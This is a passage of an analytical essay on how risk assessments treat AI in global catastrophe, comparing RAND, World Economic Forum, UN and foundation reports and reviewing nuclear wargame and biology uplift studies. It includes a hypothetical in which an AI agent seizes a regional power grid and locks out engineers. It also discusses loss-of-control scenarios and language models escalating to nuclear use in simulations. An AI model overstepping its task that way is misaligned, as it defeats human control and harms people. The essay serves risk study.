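Under the law behind the study, officials are supposed to use it to develop strategies against these dangers, so Willis and colleagues list possible measures for each one. For AI, the preventive measures include safer systems, human oversight of high-risk decisions, and a pause in development until safety protocols are in place. The researchers suggest no measures to reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe, and they consider planning for recovery "not applicable" because nobody can specify how the catastrophe would happen. They suggest more even for supervolcanoes, including an untested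 idea for containing the erupted material with tents in the stratosphere.

This seems too pessimistic given their own view of AI as an amplifier. If AI does its worst damage by helping to cause a nuclear war or a pandemic, the measures they list for those disasters would still help, including stockpiles of food and medical supplies and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The objection about unknown pathways applies only to a catastrophe that AI causes by itself.

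The government measures the RAND researchers describe include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the US government. This part of their account is out of date because the order has since been repealed, a move the Clock's board criticised in its 2026 statement.

### The World Economic Forum: 30th or 5th

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. No other risk rises as many places between the two lists. The Forum attributes the rise to anxiety about jobs, societies and security.

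The Forum collected the answers in August and September 2025. Of the 1,302 people whose responses it used, 38 per cent worked in business, 24 per cent in universities and 10 per cent in government. More than half lived in Europe or North America. The Forum drew respondents from its own network and asked everyone about all 33 risks, whatever their field. The ranking comes from the severity question, which only 1,105 of them answered.

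That question asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for two years and once for ten. The Forum then averaged the scores. AI scored 3.50 over two years, half a point below the middle of the scale, and 5.28 over ten. Thirtieth place therefore doesn't mean respondents thought AI harmless in the short term.

The wording leaves it unclear how respondents should rate a disaster that is unlikely but enormous. Suppose two people believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe within ten years. One might choose 7 because the impact would be extreme, while the other might choose 2 because the catastrophe probably won't happen. The Forum would record their identical beliefs as very different answers and average them. The same problem affects ratings of nuclear weapons, and it makes the ranking a poor guide to the rarest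 and worst outcomes.

Several other entries cover harm that AI can cause or worsen:

| Entry in the survey | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13 | 14 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
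| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |

The Forum defines the AI entry as any negative consequence of advances in AI for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". A forged video that misleads voters would fit this definition, but the disinformation entry also explicitly covers fabricated content. An AI-assisted attack on a bank would fit under both AI and cyber insecurity. The definition of unemployment includes jobs lost to automation.

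The World Economic Forum suggests that this overlap may help to explain AI's low place in the two-year list. Respondents may see AI's harms as distant, or they may regard them as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. The first explanation would mean that respondents aren't very worried about AI in the short term, while the second would mean that some of their worry about AI is included in the scores for the risks ranked second, fifth and sixth. The published averages can't show which is right, because the survey didn't ask how much of each score was due to AI.

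In the same survey, the Forum also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth. It ranked 30th for severity over two years and 5th over ten. Each person could choose only one risk for 2026, and the 4 per cent of respondents who chose AI, about 50 people, were enough to put it eighth. A small group with strong concerns can therefore move a risk up that list, whereas the severity ranking depends on everyone's average.

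Ranks can also exaggerate a change. AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, while biodiversity loss rises 24, from 26th to 2nd, but has the largest increase in severity score. The Forum's headline about AI is accurate, but the size of AI's rise in rank is partly due to how closely the scores are bunched.

### What is the Forum's ranking measuring?

Respondents rated AI as a more severe risk over the next ten years than biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or infectious diseases. Few specialists in global catastrophe would accept that ranking if severity meant the number of deaths. It makes more sense given the Forum's low threshold for a global risk, which widespread job losses would meet even if nobody died.

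The survey's results on links between risks support this reading. The Forum showed each respondent ten risks chosen at random and asked which other risks each would be likely to trigger. Its map links AI to 13 other risks, including unemployment, inequality, disinformation, cyber insecurity and surveillance, but not to armed conflict or weapons of mass destruction. However, the Forum leaves out links that fewer than a quarter of respondents chose. RAND's researchers put nuclear war and pandemics first among the dangers that AI amplifies, whereas the Forum's respondents seem to have been thinking mainly about work and public life.

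The World Economic Forum's written analysis goes further than its survey. The Forum also interviewed experts and held workshops, and its chapter on AI discusses an automated warning system starting a conflict by mistake and small groups using AI to design biological weapons. The Forum writes that "the ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems". It describes a gradual process, requiring no sudden leap in AI's abilities, in which people hand over one function after another until they have little influence over the economy, culture and government. This warning about loss of control is plainer than any in the Clock's 2026 statement, but the severity score doesn't show how many respondents shared it.

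Comparisons over time are also difficult. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that respondents in 2022 placed only two technological risks among the most severe. Cyber insecurity ranked seventh over two years, and a general entry for adverse technological advances ranked eighth over ten. In 2026, three of the top ten risks over ten years were technological. Concern has probably grown, but the list now also has a separate entry for AI.

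### How business leaders rank AI in their own countries

In a second survey, the Forum asks business leaders about risks to their own countries. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and among the top five in 20. It ranked second in Ghana, third in Indonesia, and fourth on average across South-Eastern Asia.

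These results cover nearly the same period as the global ranking in which AI came 30th. Business leaders may worry more about AI than the Forum's wider network does. They were also asked to choose five risks to one country instead of scoring each risk. A danger can be serious for a country's companies and workers without being a plausible cause of global catastrophe. The German result is therefore good evidence that German executives are concerned about AI, but it has little bearing on whether AI belongs in an index of catastrophes.

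### The UN briefing: a process behind other hazards

The briefing on escalating hazards came from the UN disaster office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. Stauffer and colleagues reviewed the research and held two consultations with experts. They also surveyed specialists in eight types of hazard about the UN catalogue and used 254 of the responses. Unlike the Forum, they didn't ask the specialists to rank the dangers by severity over a set number of years.

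Stauffer and colleagues identified ten of the catalogue's 302 hazards as having the potential to escalate globally. The ten include deadly pandemics, international armed conflict, and nuclear weapons with the "nuclear winter" that might follow their use, all familiar from other lists, along with less expected hazards such as harmful algal blooms and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. AI isn't among the ten. Stauffer and colleagues put it in a separate category with climate change, as one of the two "most transformative processes" that could create, change or amplify other hazards.

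This category is wider than RAND's idea of an amplifier. Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard from exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how easily it can harm them). In a flood, the water is the hazard, the houses on low ground are exposed, and weak walls make them vulnerable. Stauffer and colleagues think AI could affect all three. It might, for example, create a new kind of cyberattack. If every hospital in a country relied on the same AI system, one attack could reach them all. If the staff had forgotten how to work without the system, the attack would do more harm.

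The catalogue had no entry for AI, so AI's absence from the list of ten is not a judgement that algal blooms are more dangerous. The catalogue did include hazards from the "Internet of things" (everyday devices with an internet connection), and these made the final list. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that their findings could help to update the catalogue. If a future edition included AI, specialists could judge it in the same way as the other hazards, and it might then appear on both lists.

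This briefing treats climate change, like AI, as a process rather than a hazard. RAND and the Clock's board both list climate change among the main dangers, so a risk index can include a process.

### The Global Challenges Foundation: military AI only

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has the narrowest entry for AI, covering only its use in military decision-making. The foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012, also lists climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. It describes the five as today's most threatening risks of global catastrophe, but doesn't rank them or survey anyone. Each risk has a short overview and an essay by a specialist. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who sits on an international commission on military AI, wrote the essay on AI.

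This entry would cover an AI system that recommends targets or advises a commander in a nuclear crisis, but not one that helped a terrorist design a virus. It would cover a commercial system that its makers could no longer control only if the armed forces were using it. The entry therefore leaves out some of the worst outcomes that other assessors have considered. It also overlaps with the foundation's entry on weapons of mass destruction, since advice in a nuclear crisis could belong under either.

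The narrow entry suits the foundation's main interest, which is how countries can manage global risks together. Governments can negotiate about a particular military use more easily than about AI in general, and the foundation calls for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Ease of negotiation is a good reason to choose the topic, but it doesn't show that AI's other uses are less dangerous. The foundation's list also has no entry for pandemics, although RAND, the UN briefing and the Clock's board all include biological dangers.

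### Why the entries differ

The four assessments use AI in different roles and ask their contributors different things:

| Assessment | Who judges | Period | Role of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (RAND) | Research teams, one for each danger | 30 years | Mainly an amplifier, with its own row; also a possible hazard | Deeply uncertain likelihood; little evidence |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 people from its network | Two and ten years | A risk of its own, overlapping with others | 30th and 5th of 33 |
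| Stauffer and colleagues (UN briefing) | 254 survey responses and two consultations | No fixed period | An underlying process | Outside the ten escalating hazards, in a category with climate change |
| Global Challenges Foundation | The foundation and invited specialists | Present dangers | A narrow entry for military use | One of five risks, unranked |

The intended readers explain much of the difference between these assessments. RAND wrote for emergency planners, who need to know whether the evidence is good enough to act on, so it made the quality of evidence part of its result. The Forum addresses leaders in business and government, for whom unemployment and disinformation are serious risks even if nobody dies. The UN briefing was written to improve how disaster officials classify hazards, and the foundation wants international agreements.

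AI's rank also depends heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. Its highest place is fifth, in the Forum's ten-year ranking, where economic harm is enough. Neither that fifth place nor the 30th place is evidence of whether AI is likely to kill hundreds of millions of people, because the Forum didn't ask about that.

The assessors could differ in these ways and still agree about the facts. A person could accept RAND's view that AI mostly amplifies other dangers, agree with the UN briefing that it works through many hazards at once, and still support the foundation's decision to focus on military use. The number of assessments that mention AI is therefore a poor measure of how much experts agree about it.

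Loss of control is the exception. RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years, but they mainly considered a system far more capable than people. The Forum warns of a slow loss of human influence within ten years, through ordinary improvements in AI and the decisions of people who find it convenient. Evidence against a sudden takeover by a superintelligence would do little to rule out the Forum's scenario. RAND's researchers listed a similar danger, the "disempowerment of humans in decisionmaking", among the slower ones that AI could amplify, but they didn't estimate how likely it was.

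## Is AI a cause of catastrophe or does it make other causes worse?

AI could be either, depending on the catastrophe. It could do the harm itself, worsen an existing hazard, or speed up the arrival of other dangerous technologies. Which entry in an index should record the danger, and whether the entries can still be added together, depends on AI's role.

### Three roles

AI is a hazard when an AI system's actions cause harm and no other danger has to exist first. Loss of control is the usual example.

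AI is an amplifier when it worsens an existing danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use a similar idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. An "existential risk factor" raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it doesn't threaten humanity's future directly. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the war could push those countries to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence.

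AI is an accelerator when it brings forward a danger that doesn't exist yet. Mirror bacteria are a possible case. Suppose biologists could build them in five years with AI or 20 years without it, and the chance of disaster from then on is 0.1 per cent a year. Over the next ten years, the risk is about 0.5 per cent, all of it due to AI. Over a century, AI adds 15 dangerous years to the 80 there would have been anyway, so it accounts for only about a sixth of the risk. An accelerator therefore matters most in assessments that cover a short period, unless people would have used the extra time to prepare.

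People often disagree about AI's role because they disagree about what AI will become. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether the actor in any proposal about AI is people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves. Those who see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, give one of the first two answers and so treat it as an amplifier of other hazards. Those who expect highly autonomous systems think AI may become an actor, and therefore a hazard itself.

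### Four hard cases

In RAND's example of an AI adviser that gives a commander a false missile warning, nuclear weapons cause the deaths, so AI is an amplifier. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes the danger in the same way, arguing that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. If a government did hand over the launch decision, AI would play a larger part but would still be an amplifier, because it could not cause destruction on that scale without the warheads.

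A pathogen designed with AI is harder to classify. The pandemic is the hazard, but AI's role depends on its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to do harm compared with existing tools. If an expert could have made the same virus anyway, AI contributed little. If the designer would have failed without AI, it was an amplifier. If AI supplied a method that scientists would not have found for another 20 years, it was an accelerator. The virus and the death toll could be identical in all three cases, so nobody could determine AI's role from the outbreak alone.

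The third case is a war that follows disinformation. Someone uses AI to fake a video of a massacre, public anger leads to a border clash, and the clash becomes a war. AI amplifies disinformation, which amplifies the danger of war, so AI is two steps away from the deaths. If the war turned nuclear, the same deaths could fit under four entries in the World Economic Forum's survey.

In the last case, a company tells an AI agent to keep its computers running. The agent takes over the regional power network to protect their power supply and locks out the engineers, and hospitals and water pumps fail. AI is the hazard in this case, because nobody ordered an attack and there was no enemy or pathogen for it to make more dangerous.

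AI could still be the cause even though the victims died from a lack of power and clean water, because most hazards kill indirectly. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, could cause most of its deaths through hunger, by dimming the sun and ruining harvests. RAND's researchers point out that AI has no physical effect of its own, but neither does malware, which the UN includes in its catalogue of hazards. The intention of the person using the agent matters more. If a criminal had told the agent to seize the network, the event would be a cyberattack, with AI as an amplifier.

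### The counterfactual test

One way to measure AI's contribution to the risk of a catastrophe is to estimate the risk as things stand, estimate it again for a world that lacks AI but is otherwise the same, and subtract the second estimate from the first.

The second estimate is harder because the assessor has to decide what would take AI's place. A commander without an AI adviser would still have human advisers. If a tired officer would have misread the radar as often as an AI system does, AI adds nothing to the risk of nuclear war, even if an AI system's mistake starts one. The assessor must also decide which AI to remove, since a world without any machine learning would differ from this one far more than a world without today's large language models would.

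The test can also miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same result. Suppose two disinformation campaigns are running, one made with AI and one without, and either would be enough to start a war. Removing either campaign would not prevent the war, because the other would still start it. The test therefore counts neither campaign as a cause, even though together they made the war certain.

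An amplifier can also increase several parts of a risk at once. The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in American security planning, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI could increase all three by helping attackers, adding weak points to complex systems, and leaving people less time to respond. If it raised each by 20 per cent, the risk would rise by about 73 per cent, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. The federation cautions that the formula is only a rough guide because the three parts influence one another, as when attackers adapt to new defences.

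### Why the shares of blame add up to 133 per cent

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent without AI and 1.5 per cent with it. These numbers are invented. Removing AI would lower the risk by half a percentage point, a third of the total. Removing nuclear weapons would eliminate the risk entirely. Under the counterfactual test, AI is therefore responsible for 33 per cent of the risk and nuclear weapons for 100 per cent, a total of 133 per cent.

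The arithmetic is correct. The extra half point exists only when both AI and the weapons are present. Removing either one eliminates it, so the test counts it in both shares. The first percentage point depends only on the weapons, so the test counts it once.

Public health researchers have long dealt with the same problem. A heart attack may have needed both smoking and high blood pressure, so removing either would have prevented it. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* explains that risk factors overlap and that the same death can be prevented in several ways. The shares attributed to each factor can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, though Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate about such totals. For AI and nuclear weapons, each share correctly measures how much risk would disappear if people removed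 that cause and left the other in place.

But these figures can't be used together in an index whose components are meant to add up to a total. Listing nuclear war at 1.5 per cent and AI at 0.5 per cent would count some of the risk twice, so the assessor needs a rule for dividing the 1.5 per cent between the two causes.

### Dividing the total

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a well-known rule for dividing a joint result fairly. The assessor imagines adding the causes one at a time, records how much each raises the risk when it arrives, and averages the results over every possible order. With AI and nuclear weapons there are only two orders:

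| Order | Added by AI | Added by weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then weapons | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weapons first, then AI | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

AI adds nothing when it is counted before nuclear weapons, because there can be no nuclear war without them, and it adds half a point when it is counted after them. On average it receives 0.25 points, or 17 per cent of the risk, and the weapons receive the other 83 per cent. This splits the extra half point equally between the two causes that produced it. The rule also solves the problem of the two disinformation campaigns by giving each half the blame.

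The shares now add up to 100 per cent, but they depend on which causes the assessor names. Suppose the original 1 per cent risk requires both weapons and hostility between governments, and AI adds its half a percentage point only when both are present. With three causes, the Shapley value gives weapons and hostility 44 per cent each and AI 11 per cent. AI's share has fallen by a third, though the total risk is the same and removing AI would still lower it by half a point.

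The rule also gives equal weight to the order in which AI comes first, although nuclear weapons came decades before modern AI. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008), an epidemiology methods article on risk factors that act in sequence, points out that ignoring the sequence means assuming either that the factors don't influence one another or that they all do. An assessor who followed the historical order would give nuclear weapons 1 point and AI 0.5, or 67 and 33 per cent.

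AI's share of the same danger could therefore be 11, 17 or 33 per cent. An index that reports a share for AI should state the rule it used to calculate it, because readers can't work out the rule from the percentage. The half point is the useful figure for a government deciding whether to keep AI out of nuclear command, because it measures what the government would gain by keeping it out.

### Should the index subtract AI's benefits?

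The counterfactual test measures AI's net effect, because a world without AI would lack both its dangers and its benefits, such as any vaccines it helped to develop sooner or any early warnings of outbreaks it helped to provide. Suppose AI-designed pathogens add 0.4 points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic, while better vaccines and warnings remove 0.3. The net effect is then an increase of 0.1 points. If the benefits removed 0.5 points instead, AI would lower the risk overall, and an index that applied the test consistently would have to subtract 0.1 points for AI.

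Published work on AI differs in whether it considers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that AI could help people deal with existential risks, but say they do not aim to assess its net effect. Their argument can therefore show that AI makes some catastrophes more likely, but not that it raises the total risk. The US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) assesses how AI could help people create biological threats and calls for investment in AI that detects and counters them.

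*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to calculate the net effect of superintelligence on existential risk. It estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent, but leave people exposed to other dangers for another year. It puts the risk of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together. These risks are tiny in any single year, so delay lowers the total risk if there are no other dangers. The result depends heavily on the estimate for AI, which is far less certain than the one for natural causes.

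Anyone deciding whether the world would be safer without AI, or calculating the total chance of catastrophe, needs to know AI's net effect, since vaccines that prevent deaths lower that chance. But few governments face a choice between having AI and not having it. A government might be able to restrict AI's use in designing pathogens and keep its help with vaccines, which would remove 0.4 points of risk in the example above. The restriction would seem hardly worthwhile if it were judged by the net figure of 0.1 points.

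A list of dangers meant to guide safeguards should therefore report AI's harms without subtracting its benefits, and list the benefits separately. It should treat other technologies the same way. An assessor who subtracts AI's benefits from its entry should also subtract from the nuclear entry any wars that nuclear deterrence has prevented.

### The argument for counting amplifiers

The case for including AI as an amplifier can be set out in four steps:

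1. An index of human-made catastrophe should include anything that makes such a catastrophe substantially more likely or more severe.
2. An amplifier can do this by making another hazard worse.
3. AI substantially worsens at least one such hazard, for example nuclear war or pandemics.
4. AI therefore belongs in the index.

The third step is a factual claim that could turn out to be false. The first two are why many assessors count climate change. Stauffer and colleagues note that much existential risk research leaves climate change out because it doesn't seem to threaten human survival directly. They include it because it worsens extreme weather, disrupts food supplies and damages infrastructure, which also leaves societies less able to deal with unrelated dangers. Someone who counts climate change for these reasons can't reject AI merely because its effects are indirect.

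The comparison with climate change is weaker in other respects. Climate scientists can apply the counterfactual test by running a model of the atmosphere with and without the greenhouse gases people have added, and comparing how often a severe heatwave occurs. Nobody has a comparable model for AI and nuclear war. Climate change also produces physical hazards of its own, such as heatwaves and rising seas. AI's effects are more mixed too, so it is harder to be sure that the net effect is harmful.

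Critics can object that the first two steps would include far too many causes. Poverty, distrust between governments and air travel make some catastrophes worse, and an index that included them all would be of little use as a guide. The Clock's board already leaves one amplifier, autocracy, off its list.

The word "substantially" provides an answer, because an assessor could include an amplifier only if removing it would cut the total risk by at least, say, a tenth. AI would easily pass in the invented nuclear example, where removing it cuts the risk by a third. Autocracy might pass too, in which case the assessor should either include it or limit the index to technologies. But this threshold requires an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk, so the argument for including AI can be no stronger than the evidence for that estimate.

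### The argument for counting only hazards

The opposing argument starts from the need to avoid overlap:

1. The entries in an index should not record the same harm twice.
2. Every death in a catastrophe comes about through some hazard.
3. A complete list of hazards, each assessed as it stands in today's world, therefore already includes the harm that amplifiers do.
4. A separate entry for an amplifier would record some of that harm again.
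5. Only hazards should have entries.

The UN catalogue nearly follows this rule. According to *Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a review by the UN disaster office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), the original list left out "underlying disaster risk drivers (such as climate change)". The reviewers also merged four tsunami entries, one per trigger, because a tsunami has the same effects whatever sets it off. By the same reasoning, a nuclear war needs only one entry, whether or not an AI system helped to start it.

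The revised list of 281 hazards in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* still has no entry for AI or climate change. It does include nuclear agents, biological agents and international armed conflict, through which AI might do harm, and the climate-related hazards of heatwaves and sea level rise.

The argument still allows AI to be a hazard in its own right, as in the case of the seized power network. It is less clear whether the UN catalogue would accept that hazard. Under the original criteria, a hazard had to be able to affect a community and be measurable in space and time, and measures had to exist both to prevent it and to respond to it. RAND's researchers could suggest no way to reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe, so loss of control might fail the last criterion, but that wouldn't make it less of a concern.

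The argument is weakest at its third step, which assumes that the assessors of each hazard have allowed for AI. A nuclear specialist who relied on the record since 1945 might estimate the yearly risk at 1 per cent when AI had already raised it to 1.5 per cent. If AI had no entry of its own, the index would omit the extra half a percentage point. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, argues more broadly that researchers who look only at hazards overlook weaknesses in human societies and slow, indirect routes to catastrophe, which may be more likely than a single event that kills everyone.

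Defenders of the rule can reply that the specialist should correct the nuclear estimate, which would correct the total without a separate entry for AI. But someone would have to study how AI affects each hazard, and the UN catalogue shows how easily that work falls behind. In 2025, UNDRR and ISC added diagrams showing which hazards trigger others. They described amplifying effects only in the text, where information was available, and acknowledge that much work remains on them.

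An index can meet both concerns if it lists hazards and drivers separately. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) make this distinction in their work on governing global catastrophic risk and call for research on how hazards and drivers are related. In the invented example, nuclear war would count towards the total as 1.5 per cent. A separate table of drivers would show that the total would be half a percentage point lower without AI. Nobody would add up the figures in the second table, so they could overlap without distorting the index.

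## How strong is the evidence that AI worsens nuclear, biological and other known dangers?

Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the yearly risk of nuclear war or any other catastrophe. An assessor who wanted figures for a table of drivers would have to use narrower measurements: what language models recommend in imaginary crises, how far novices get in a laboratory with AI's help, how often AI systems break through simulated networks, and how well they persuade people. AI's effect is clearest for cyberattacks and persuasion, although neither seems likely to kill hundreds of millions of people without setting off another disaster.

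### Nuclear war in simulated crises

AI might contribute to a nuclear war if it gives a leader bad advice, leaves less time to check a warning, or is trusted more than it should be. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. According to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs article, only his judgement prevented a possible counterattack. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI system might not have overruled it.

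In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models behave in a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

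In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Nuclear threats and strikes made an opponent back down only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, so a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

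Payne's rules help explain these results. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Neither side could win by making peace, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more severe one. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis.

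That objection matters most for the gravest outcome, all-out nuclear war, which models reached three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this himself and cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use with a different design. The researchers, from a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one action from a short list. They gave each model every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them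 more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

The figures of 95 per cent and 2 per cent look contradictory partly because Payne counted games rather than single choices. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules and from how each side reacted to the other's escalation, which a single question can't reproduce.

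For a government considering such a system, inconsistent advice may be as worrying as aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes something milder. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

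Neither study included people, so neither can show whether AI advice is more dangerous than human advice. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier wargame that compared models with national security experts in a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts. The danger depends on what people do with AI advice, so a closer test would have experienced officers handle the same crisis with and without it.

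### Human judgement and promises of human control

Slovic and Lin argue that even accurate information can lead to disaster. In their hypothetical exercise, an AI system correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official misinterprets the movement as a sign of possible preparations.

They support the argument with a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Researchers asked respondents to imagine a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by only slightly fewer, 27.6 per cent, of those who read that it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

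The researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the less deadly strike now looked moderate. The experiment didn't involve AI, so it shows a human weakness, not an effect of AI. It is relevant because an AI system that drafts a leader's options would affect which ones the leader sees together.

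Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, they asked more than 100 British members of parliament to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. The politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence when an automated system, rather than people, would carry out the threat. Most did not change their position, but the result still gives governments a reason to automate their nuclear forces or pretend they have.

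However, Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle together in 2024, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending their agreement to all nuclear-armed states.

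These promises cover only the final decision, so a government could still use AI to screen the warning, rank the options or draft the advice a president reads before deciding. Chatham House also points to the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a major obstacle to making AI safe for this work. Engineers can test a warning system on data from thousands of ordinary days but have almost none from crises, when its mistakes would matter most.

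Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report a stronger warning from Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July. The assembly said that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions. This is a judgement about where governments are heading, so an assessor should treat it as opinion rather than measurement.

In slides for Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, Lin (2025) points out that nuclear forces use computers for everything from maintaining warheads to advising on their use. He says adding AI doesn't necessarily improve or harm any of these tasks, and he gives no single verdict covering them all. An assessor would therefore need to know which tasks each government has given to AI, and governments keep much of that secret.

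### How much help would-be attackers get in biology

The main question in biology is how much AI helps someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest public trial of such help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

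Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but too few people finished to rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

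Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 86 per cent. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model.

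The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much larger effect on planning in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. The two results can both be right if AI helps people more with finding and organising information than with work they must do by hand. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' study, the AI group's lead in the intermediate steps did not carry through to the end.

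Even a precise figure for uplift would leave out part of the risk. Hong and colleagues recruited their participants, so they couldn't find out whether AI encourages more people to try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also tripled the number of attempts, successes would rise by a factor of 4.2. The participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist would need less help with the hands-on work and might get more from the models' knowledge. Models have also improved since mid-2025, so the trial doesn't set an upper limit on what current ones could do.

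But completing these exercises falls far short of causing a pandemic. An attacker would still need a pathogen that spreads easily and kills on a huge scale, and health services would respond once people fell ill. The chance of causing a pandemic is therefore very small, and it would still be very small if multiplied by 1.4.

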